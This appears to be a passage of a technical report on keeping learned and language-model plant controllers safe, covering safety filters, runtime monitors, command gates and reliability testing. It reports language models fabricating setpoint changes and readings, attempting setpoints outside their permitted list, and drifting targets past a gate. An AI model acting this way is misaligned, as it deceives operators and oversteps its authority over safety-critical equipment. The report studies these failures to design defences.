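| Predictive filter | A model that is accurate over the whole prediction, and a terminal set | A larger optimisation at every step |

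The larger optimisation can be slow. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network as the plant model and reports computation times from 0.04 seconds in the easiest test to 37 seconds in the hardest. Thirty-seven seconds would be too slow for the column, where the monitor has to respond within five.

### Experiments with safety filters

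Yin and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated process of four connected water tanks, with limits on the water levels and pump inputs. One was a conventional predictive filter. The other had the same mathematical structure, but reinforcement learning had set its parameters without a plant model. The researchers sent both filters deliberately bad commands, either by using a conventional controller with added noise or by requesting the maximum pump input for 50 steps. They made 100 runs of 100 steps for each case. The corrections in the table are total squared differences between the requested and applied inputs, so a smaller number means the filter interfered less.

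| Commands | Steps outside limits, no filter | With either filter | Correction, conventional filter | Correction, learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate noise | 41.0% | 0% | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| Strong noise | 49.1% | 0% | 9.3 | 25.3 |
| Maximum input for 50 steps | 93.6% | 0% | 62.0 | 60.7 |

The conventional filter needed 2.57 million arithmetic operations per step and the learned one 21,500. A modest processor running at 100 million operations a second would take about 26 milliseconds for the first and 0.2 milliseconds for the second. Both are fast enough for tanks or a column, so the learned filter's speed would not justify its larger corrections here. Its advantage is that it needs no plant model. The formal certificate that Yin and colleagues derive for it applies only to linear plants and only if the optimiser runs until it converges, but the fast version stops after a fixed number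 of iterations.

The conventional filter did much worse on a cart balancing a pole. In one tracking test, the cart-pole was outside its limits for 23% of steps without a filter and 68% with the conventional filter. With stronger noise, the filter found no solution. Yin and colleagues blame its short look-ahead, which let it accept commands that led step by step into states it could not recover from. Its linear approximation of a nonlinear system may also have contributed.

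The corrections do not measure lost production or comfort. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) measured comfort directly in a simulated heating system with an energy budget. The filter enforced the budget and only slightly increased departures from the comfortable temperature range. A cautious filter can reduce performance far more. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a strict acceptance test let through only 4.4% of a learned controller's proposals for a robot arm. A more tolerant test accepted 97.1%, still with no violations under the conditions the designers had assumed.

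### How supervision fails

**A wrong plant model** can make a filter approve a command it should block. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a limiter that had to keep an outlet temperature below 890 kelvin in a simulated nuclear plant. The limiter reduced the requested power to a level that its fast approximate model predicted would be safe. The temperature still exceeded the limit in the detailed simulation because the approximate model had slightly underpredicted it.

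The barrier filter on the column has the same weakness. If fouling reduces the condenser's capacity from 10 tonnes to 9, the filter still allows 10 tonnes of steam at 6.7 bar, and the pressure keeps rising. The filter keeps reducing the steam after the pressure passes its limit, but on these figures the pressure would level off only at 7.2 bar, and the column trips before then. Engineers can allow for known errors by assuming a smaller condenser, but the filter then intervenes more often on days when the condenser is clean.

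A filter may also do nothing. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter never enforced a speed limit on two simulated robots, because its constraint was so loose that every command satisfied it. An owner can detect this by sending dangerous commands to the filter on a simulator before relying on it. The tests should include extreme commands, because a filter that handles milder ones may still fail. On a real hydraulic test bench, the filter in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) stabilised a badly tuned controller but failed when the controller's gain was too high.

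A fault in a shared sensor can mislead both the controller and its monitor, just as it can mislead both the controller and the trip. The monitor should therefore have its own transmitter and compare its reading with the controller's.

The fallback may also be unfit for the state the plant is in when it takes over. Suppose it is a proportional-integral controller that has been idle for a day with a temperature target slightly above the actual temperature. Its integral term has been growing all that time, so when it takes over at 6.7 bar, its first command may be to open the steam valve fully. Sha and colleagues avoid such jolts during planned upgrades by letting the new software calculate for a while before its output reaches the plant. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the fallback has to run continuously in the background, with its integral term adjusted to match the commands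 actually in use. Engineers should also test it from high pressures, low levels and half-finished start-ups, since it will take over in those conditions.

**Rapid switching** begins when the monitor returns control too early. The fallback brings the pressure just below 6.7 bar, the learned controller takes over and pushes it up again, and the repeated switching wears out the steam valve. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. The column could use a separate threshold for returning control, for example a pressure below 6 bar for at least 30 minutes. An operator should find out why the switch happened before restoring the learned controller, because it is likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Filters that correct commands continuously can also make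 the output jump back and forth, which Jäger and colleagues list as a drawback.

An unprepared operator is too slow to be the fallback for a fast rise in pressure. If the operator needs three minutes to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act, the threshold formula gives 7.0 − 0.02 × (5 + 180) = 3.3 bar, which is below the column's normal 5 bar. An automatic fallback therefore has to act first and hold the column steady for as long as the operator needs. The display should show what the learned controller was doing and why the monitor rejected it.

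### Whether several versions fail independently

Instead of a simple fallback, an owner might install three learned controllers and follow the majority. If each made a dangerous error on 1% of hot afternoons and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.03% of them. But if all three had learned from a simulator that overstates the condenser's capacity, they could all be wrong on the same afternoons, and the majority's error rate would stay close to 1%.

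In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on ordinary software. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million further cases. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of cases.

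However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four of them, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

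Knight and Leveson caution that this result concerns one problem and does not show that multiple versions are useless, only that they may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

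N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models can write extra versions with little effort (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Networks trained on one simulator, or programs written by one language model, probably have more in common than the work of 27 students. Different designs are more promising, because a fallback that follows a written rule and reads its own transmitter at least does not share the network's training data.

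A backup that is an exact copy of the active unit can fail for the same reason, as happened on the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds after the flight sequence began, both units tried to convert a number too large for the 16 bits available, and both shut down. The standby unit failed first, one 72-millisecond cycle before the active one, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The computer then treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

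The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the number had always fitted. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had protected similar conversions but not this one, because they believed the number could not grow too large. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. The Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

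The designers had programmed each unit to shut down after any software error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, where the other unit would probably still work, but not for a design error present in both. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. On the column, the monitor should also check continuously that the fallback is running, and withdraw the learned controller's authority if it is not. It should reject an error code that arrives in place of a pressure reading.

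### Why the monitor does not replace the trip

The plant still needs the trip at 7 bar, even with a monitor that switches correctly at 6.7 bar, if that monitor runs in the basic control system and so shares its processor, network and control valve. If the valve sticks open, steam will keep flowing even if the monitor switches to a perfect fallback controller. The trip has its own transmitters, logic and shutoff valves, as the earlier section on separation explained.

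Simplex does not require that separation. In the design by Sha and colleagues, the trusted software can run on the same computer as the untrusted software, protected by separate memory and a higher priority. These protections work only if the operating system works. The IEC 61511 limit on credit for basic control therefore applies to the monitor too, however good its proof. That limit is a risk reduction factor of 10. If the owner already claims that factor for the automatic steam cutback at 6 bar, the owner can claim no further credit for the monitor when a control-system failure starts the event.

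Moving the monitor into the safety PLC would give it better hardware, but it would also add the fallback controller and the calculation of recoverable states to software that engineers try to keep small. The trip makes only one comparison and closes the shutoff valves. It also has a larger margin for error than the monitor. Even if the pressure rises at 0.04 bar per second, twice the rate the monitor's designers assumed, it takes 25 seconds to rise from the trip point to 8 bar, where the relief valve opens, and the shutoff valves need only a few seconds to close.

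## Checking a language model's commands before they reach the plant

A language model that supervises a plant proposes setpoints every few minutes, or a series of recovery steps after a fault. A command gate is a fixed check that admits or blocks each proposal before it reaches the plant. It follows the same principle as Simplex and shields, but because proposals are infrequent, the gate has time for checks that would be too slow for a faster controller, such as simulating the plant's next half hour.

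### What the check has to know

A distillation column may run safely with a tray temperature setpoint of 128 degrees on a cool morning but trip with the same setpoint on a hot afternoon. A gate that checks only the command will either allow the setpoint both times or block it both times, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested language models on 15 pairs of cases drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair use the same command, but the machine is in a different state in each, so the correct answers are opposite. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable while a light curtain, a beam that detects people reaching into the machine, is clear, but not while something interrupts the beam.

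A short proof shows that no check can handle such a pair from the text alone. The check receives identical input in both states. If it always answers the same input in the same way, it gets exactly one of the two cases right. If it answers at random and says "allow" with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe state and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one, so the expected number of correct answers is

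*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

A more capable model cannot improve on this, because the missing information is not in its input.

The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each model solved, meaning that it answered both cases correctly.

| Model | Command only | With the plant's rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
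| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without state came from models that gave varying answers to identical prompts. When Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states within each pair, the models correctly reversed both answers in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, in the table's order. The better models were therefore using the values, though the swap test doesn't show how.

Given only the commands, Mistral Small refused all 50 cases and Mistral 7B allowed all 50, so neither distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones. Overall accuracy would have hidden this. Mistral Small scored 66% because 33 of the cases were unsafe, and Mistral 7B scored 34%.

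An ordinary program that applied the rules to the machine state solved all 15 pairs. The same rules had defined the correct answers, so this result shows only that the inputs were sufficient to determine those answers, not that the rules would keep a real machine safe. Still, engineers have little reason to use a language model to apply a rule they can write down.

The scores are weak evidence about current models. The four models tested are small, the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules, and the state values were complete, up to date and clearly labelled. Nobody executed the commands, even on a simulator. The proof does not depend on any of this, and it also applies to the content filters that companies sell for screening prompts. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of the 28, but also flagged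 26 of 49 harmless commands.

On the column, the gate should therefore read the pressure and the cooling-water temperature from its own transmitters, never from the model's description of the plant. It should read them again just before it writes the setpoint, because the state can change between the check and the action.

### A gate that simulates the next 30 minutes

Rosenthal tested a gate on a simulated 40-stage distillation column that control researchers often use as a benchmark. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes two targets, one for the composition of the top product and one for the bottom product. The experiment compares four configurations:

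| Configuration | Source of the targets | Controller that pursues them |
|---|---|---|
| Loops alone | Fixed by the operator | Conventional loops |
| Model-predictive control alone | Fixed by the operator | Linear model-predictive controller |
| Language model | Language model | The same model-predictive controller |
| Language model with gate | Language model, subject to the gate | The same model-predictive controller |

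For each proposal, the gate copies the column's present state into a simulator and runs it 30 minutes ahead, holding the feed constant. It then checks the predicted path against nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and actuator range. If the path breaks any constraint, or if the simulation fails, the gate blocks the proposal and applies the last target it accepted. It also logs the constraint and the margin. The gate has no learned parts, so an engineer can reproduce every decision. None of the nine constraints limits pressure, so the owner of the example column would have to add a pressure constraint and a simulator that predicts pressure.

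Without the gate, the language model performed better than model-predictive control alone on one task and worse on another. Rosenthal measured the accumulated error, which is the gap between the compositions and their specified values added up over time, and compared the 95th percentiles across 16 operating points. When the column had to move to its targets from unsuitable starting settings, the error was 58.6 for the language model and 162.1 for model-predictive control. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the error was 3.90 for the language model and 0.38 for model-predictive control.

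Rosenthal attributes the first result to the linear controller, which uses a straight-line approximation of the column that is inaccurate far from its operating point. A nonlinear controller might have removed the language model's advantage, but the experiment did not include one. About 416 of the language model's 800 runs on that task failed, so if the error figures cover only completed runs, they overstate its accuracy. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, completed 33 of 800 runs.

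The evidence against using a language model for steady operation is stronger. Nemotron-3-Super was also worse than model-predictive control at rejecting disturbances, though by a factor of about 1.7 instead of ten. When Rosenthal had DeepSeek set the targets for the conventional loops, the column did worse after every feed disturbance than with fixed targets. After a 20% rise in feed flow, the median error was 1.02 with DeepSeek and 0.33 without it. Rosenthal recommends model-predictive control as the default and a gated language model only for moving to new targets, but has not tested that combination.

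### Targets that drift past the gate

The worst failures began when the feed flow rose by 20% at one operating point. As the product compositions moved away from their targets, the language model adopted the new compositions as targets, and the controller then adjusted the plant to match them. This happened in six of ten runs. In one, the lighter component reached 69% of the bottom product, against an original target of 1%. The prompt included an instruction to minimise the error but did not make clear that this meant the error relative to the operator's original targets.

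The gate reduced the worst accumulated error at this operating point from 11.5 to 0.77, and the median from 6.4 to 0.49. But it did not catch the start of the drift, because each early proposal was a small step and the simulated half hour that followed it satisfied all nine constraints. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, so the gate held the column away from its specification. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to within 0.001 of the specified compositions during the hour.

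The same thing could happen on the example column. Suppose each extra degree of tray temperature adds 0.2 bar of pressure, the column starts at 120 degrees and 5 bar, and the gate blocks any proposal that would take the pressure above 6.5 bar. A model that adds one degree at a time can reach 127 degrees. The gate blocks 128 and holds the column at 127, where the pressure is 6.4 bar and the 6-bar alarm is sounding. Falling back to a fixed, conservative setpoint would avoid this, as would limiting the total change since an operator last approved the setpoint.

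Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked better than the gate. The drift disappeared in all ten runs, and the error fell to 0.13. But Rosenthal could write that instruction only after finding the fault, and tried it only on DeepSeek. An owner needs the gate as well as the instruction, because the gate limits the damage from faults that nobody has found yet.

### A target that lies on a safety limit

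In a larger test, the gate examined 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. Of those blocks, 534 came from a single constraint, which capped the purity of the top product at 0.99. The operator's target for that purity was also 0.99, so the high number of blocks is weak evidence that the model was dangerous or the gate useful.

After many of the feed disturbances, the model-predictive controller settled above its target purity by a harmless 0.00004 to 0.0006. The simulated path therefore broke the limit whatever the language model proposed, even if it proposed the operator's own target.

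| What the block did | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a different target with the operator's target | 318 |
| Replaced the operator's target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the gate had not yet accepted any target | 51 |

Fifty of the 51 runs that ended this way were at one operating point. The language model had behaved well there without a gate, but the gate made the column impossible to operate.

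Rosenthal counts the 318 replacements as corrections of harmful proposals, and at the normal operating point they reduced the error or left it unchanged. But under three of the five test conditions at that point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 proposals and the column ran on the operator's fixed targets. The improvement came from removing the language model from control, which an owner could do without a gate.

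The remedy is to set the target further from the limit than the controller usually overshoots. A target of 0.989 would leave a margin of 0.001, which is more than the largest overshoot here. Rosenthal proposed such a margin but did not test it. The gate also needs an approved default for its first decision.

The gate's reported detection rate of 100% is not evidence of safety either. Rosenthal calculated it by comparing each verdict with the margins the gate itself had logged, and points out that the result was bound to be 100%. The gate let through the early steps of the drift, but the calculation does not count them as misses.

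### Recovery steps after a fault

When equipment fails, the plant may need something other than a new setpoint, such as starting a standby pump. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a recovery framework from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. A conventional monitor identifies the fault. One language-model agent then chooses a target operating state, and another chooses the valve positions, pump commands or setpoints. The framework tests these choices in a simulator and uses fixed rules to accept or reject the result. After a rejection, the language model receives feedback on what went wrong and tries again. If no attempt is accepted within a set limit, a conventional fallback takes over.

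They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated reactor.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
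| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the reactor, a run counts as a failure if the fallback took over, so a failed run is not necessarily unsafe. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the mixing plant were mostly additions. It never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it often switched on the degraded main pump as well. Telling it what was wrong did not always help. With the stuck cooling valve, it never recovered after the rules rejected its first proposal.

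These tests were easier than real recovery because the framework told the language model which fault had occurred. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can check a proposal only against faults that someone has already modelled. A gate that assumes a clean condenser when the real one is fouled therefore fails in the same way as the barrier filter in the previous section. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the predicted path with the real one while a slow action is under way. If the two diverge on the column, the gate could stop admitting changes and return to conservative setpoints.

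The tutorial also distinguishes simulation from symbolic checks, which test whether the named equipment exists and whether the plant's operating sequence permits the step. Symbolic checks take almost no computation, so the model can make many attempts, but they cannot detect that a cooling valve is already fully open and cannot provide more cooling.

### Comparing the checks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several kinds of check on a simulated reactor and distillation column with 11 independent interlocks. Of 20 scenarios with one or more faults, 18 ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened. Three of the four language models, working with a check, reduced that to between five and eight.

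The choice of check mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops when the only check was whether the plant could execute the command, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 with a language model as the judge, so using that judge was worse than adding no further check. A language model used as a judge may share the misunderstandings of the model it supervises, a problem the earlier section on generated code described for programs and their properties.

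In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could prevent a stop. The example column would be in the same situation if its cooling water failed. The high-pressure trip is then the right outcome, and a gate should not keep requesting new commands from the model while the pressure rises.

The experiment favoured the language models because the simulator used for checking matched the simulated plant exactly and simulated time stopped while the models were deciding.

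### Evidence and authority

A proposal can pass a simulation and still be one that the model had no authority to make. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, set out a way of testing industrial language models on the actions they propose, separately from their diagnoses. A model may correctly diagnose lost cooling and then recommend something that breaks the plant's procedures. Each proposal has to pass five checks, which would look like this on the example column:

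| Check | Question for a proposed temperature setpoint |
|---|---|
| Complete record | Does the proposal state the setpoint, the value and the evidence in the required form? |
| Valid evidence | Are the pressure readings recent and from a trusted transmitter? |
| Hazard | Does the proposal take account of the condenser's reduced capacity? |
| Authority and procedure | May the model change this setpoint without an operator's approval? |
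| Physical consequences | Does the pressure stay within its limits for the whole look-ahead period? |

A proposal that fails any of the five is ineligible, and only eligible proposals receive a score for usefulness. This rule makes sense for a live gate too, because an average over all five would let a clear explanation make up for an excessive pressure.

The framework has three levels of authority. At the lowest, the model only advises. At the next, it proposes corrective actions for a person to approve, and at the highest, it proposes actions within a fixed list and operating range. Its authority can shrink during an episode, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model cannot gain authority by claiming the situation requires it. Keeping the plant as it is, asking for a measurement to be verified, and calling a person are all valid answers. In one of the distillation cases,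 calling a person is the only right answer.

ADMITBench evaluates recorded proposals and does not check commands in a running plant. Misra and colleagues wrote the two published profiles themselves, for a reactor and a distillation column, and have not published results for any model. The fixed rules that helped Llama 3.2 3B in OperAItor come from the same approach, which is some evidence that it works. Any verdict still depends on people having written the plant's rules correctly.

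### Which setpoints the model may write

The best evidence from real equipment comes from *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), in which language models could change setpoints on a test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a chamber. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint. A fixed gate checked whether the command named that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed anything. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. After writing a value, the gate read it back from the plant.

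The models brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The gate refused 25 of their 61 commands. Of those refused, 15 named a setpoint that the run did not permit, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step. The models were not given the limits and had to infer them from the refusals, so the refusal rate would probably be lower in normal use.

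Many of the refused commands made engineering sense. In 11 cases the model tried to adjust the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documentation recommends changing together with the permitted setpoint. A language model that understands how a plant's parts interact will look for every setpoint that could help, so the gate has to enforce the list of permitted setpoints. On the example column, that list would contain only the tray temperature and reflux setpoints. It would exclude valve positions, controller tuning, alarm limits and interlock overrides.

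In at least four runs, the models also reported setpoint changes that they had never made. In one of these runs, the model issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and it invented readings to confirm four of them. Operators should therefore see the gate's log of what it wrote and read back, and not rely on the model's summary.

### Slow answers and hosted models

Runs in the fault-recovery tests averaged between 31 and 54 seconds, depending on the plant, fault and model. That is fast enough for a controller that writes setpoints every five minutes, but too slow for a sudden rise in pressure, which the runtime monitor and the trip have to handle.

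Sometimes the model's answer never arrives. In an early attempt to test a Nemotron model through a free hosted service, Rosenthal recorded 1,100 failed runs, 932 of them caused by usage limits, server errors or time-outs. In the experiments, a time-out ended the run, with no retry and no substitute model. This kept the data clean, but a plant has to keep running even when the model doesn't answer.

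If the gate admits no new setpoint, the basic control system can keep the last one, but only for a limited time, because a setpoint that was right at noon may be wrong by three o'clock, when the cooling water is warmer. The owner can therefore give each setpoint an expiry time. If the column receives no new admitted setpoint within ten minutes, for instance, the basic control system could move gradually to conservative values and alert the operator. The gate should recheck a late answer against fresh readings or discard it.

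A hosted model may also run with different settings from those the owner chose. Rosenthal asked the hosting provider, Novita, to turn off DeepSeek's reasoning, the working a model writes before its answer, for the first attempt at each decision. Novita's prompt template did not apply this setting, so the model reasoned every time. All the main results are therefore for the model with reasoning on.

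This setting can affect whether the column is stable. In tuning tests with a Nemotron model at the highest randomness setting, control was unstable without reasoning and steady with it. If a provider corrected its template, the owner could have a different controller under the same model name. The gate can detect some of these changes by checking each reply for signs of the expected settings, such as whether it includes reasoning, and can reject replies that do not match. Running the model on the plant's own computers gives the owner more control over the template and settings, but the owner still has to check that the software applies them.

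## How much testing and operating experience can show

Command gates, runtime monitors and trips limit the harm a learned controller can do. An owner has to run the controller, first on a simulator and then on the plant, to find out how often these protections will have to act.

### Stages before full control

Engineers can commission a learned controller in five stages, each of which gives it more influence over the plant. On the distillation column, the stages might look like this:

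| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad setpoints in rare events, such as lost cooling water | Errors in the simulator | The column trips in conditions it should survive |
| Hardware in the loop | Wrong units, lost messages, slow answers | Errors in the simulator | The fallback does not take over when the connection drops |
| Running beside the existing controller | Bad proposals on real readings | How the column would respond to them | The controller proposes an unsafe setpoint |
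| Limited authority | The column's response to small changes | Behaviour outside the permitted range | The monitor takes over, or the column responds differently from the simulator |
| Full authority | Effects of seasons, fouling and wear | Rare events that have not happened yet | Any of the above, or a demand on the trip |

In simulation, engineers can safely cut off the cooling water a thousand times. But the results depend on how accurately the simulation models the condenser, and the real condenser may be dirtier than the simulated one.

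A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real PLC, network and controller computer to a simulated column. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives two conditions for estimating software reliability from tests: the test hardware must closely match the operational hardware, and the test inputs must follow the same distribution as the real ones. Hardware in the loop helps meet the first condition, but the second is harder because engineers tend to test the events they already worry about.

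In the third stage, the controller reads live measurements and logs setpoints that nobody applies. The column still follows the operators' setpoints, so it never reaches the states the learned controller would have taken it to. A controller that raises its own target one degree at a time, like the drifting language model in the previous section, could look harmless at this stage because each proposal starts from a state the operators chose.

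Limiting the controller's authority at first exposes such drift while the possible damage is small. For example, the owner might let the controller move the temperature setpoint by up to 2 degrees from the operator's value, on day shifts only, and widen the range after a fixed period without trouble.

The owner should write down the stopping conditions before each stage begins, because a team under pressure to finish can explain away almost any single event. After a stop or any change to the trained model, the controller should go back to simulation.

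### The 3/*T* rule

Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

*λ* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence means a test with no failures would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the true failure rate were above the limit. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

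| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper limit per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 4 years | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 34 years (300,000 hours) | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

The last row matters most for the column, because 10⁻⁵ per hour is the lowest dangerous failure rate that IEC 61511 lets an owner assume for an ordinary control system. Showing by experience alone that a learned controller achieves that rate would take 34 years at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6 and the time to 53 years. One dangerous failure during the test has a similar effect, raising the numerator to 4.7 at 95% confidence.

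The rule also assumes that the owner counts every attempt. A controller that fails dangerously every 12 days on average has about a 5% chance of completing a 35-day test without a dangerous failure. If its developers restart the test after each failure, it has a better than even chance of doing so within 14 attempts.

Running identical controllers on ten columns would reduce the 34 years to 3.4, if the columns operate under the same conditions. Parallel testing is still too slow for the strictest requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is in the range they call moderate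 reliability, where testing is possible in principle but usually too slow for a plant owner.

Testing faster than real time is more promising for the column than for an aircraft, because the column's controller makes far fewer decisions per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second and 1.3 years for one with a single input a day. The column's controller makes 12 decisions an hour, or 3.6 million in 300,000 hours, and a simulator could run them all in 100 hours at a tenth of a second each. A language model that needs 30 seconds per proposal would take 3.4 years, or about 12 days if the owner ran 100 copies at once. Such a test is well worth doing, but it measures the failure rate on a simulated column, which may differ from the rate on the real one.

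### Same version, same conditions, every failure noticed

The rule applies to one version of the controller. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if the software tested is the version the claim covers, and each new version of an autonomous vehicle's software needs some road testing of its own. If the owner of the column retrains the controller every month and restarts the count each time, no version will accumulate more than about 730 hours, and the upper limit will never fall below about 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, however many years the column runs.

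Operating conditions also have to stay the same. A clean test in January includes no hot afternoons, so it provides no evidence about the column's most dangerous condition. A full year might contain 100 hours in which the condenser is near its capacity. If nothing goes wrong in those hours, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures is 3/100, or about one in every 33 such hours.

The third assumption, that someone notices every failure, is hard to meet on a well-protected plant. If the runtime monitor replaces a bad setpoint and the pressure stays normal, the log may not show a failure. The owner should record each takeover and replay it on a simulator without the monitor to find out whether the pressure would have reached 7 bar.

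Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this kind of replay for self-driving cars. In their invented example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A less detailed log would show only that there were four errors, all of which could have been missed dangers. They find that reliability claims based on less detailed logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail.

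### Fixing faults between tests

When a controller fails, developers usually find the cause, retrain the model or edit the prompt, and test again. Reliability growth models are statistical methods that use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why these models save less testing than one might hope. In their data from a command and control system, the predicted time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Reliability had improved by a factor of 3.6, but the total test time had risen by a factor of 12. Testing reveals the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only once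 in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Most of these models also assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair to a safety-critical program can do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures. This is an even greater concern with retraining, which can change every parameter in a network. A programmer who corrects the reset line in the column's trip can see which other lines stay the same, but a developer who retrains the controller to handle hot afternoons has no similar assurance that it still handles cold mornings as it did before.

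### Partial credit for earlier evidence

Discarding all operating experience after every change is wasteful, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse some of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable remains. They also treat retraining as a change of context, but the example keeps the car's software fixed, and they leave software changes to future work. An owner who retrains a controller therefore cannot assume that the figure of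 120 applies.

Evidence from other kinds of verification can also shorten the test. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states, before any operation, how confident they are that the system meets a strict target. The calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose proofs and simulations justify 80% confidence that the column's controller fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour. If each hour counts as one trial, about 173,000 hours (20 years) without a dangerous failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ an hour. Starting from 90% would reduce this to 9.5 years, but few owners could justify 90% for a trained network today. Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true, so these times are only roughly comparable with the 34 years.

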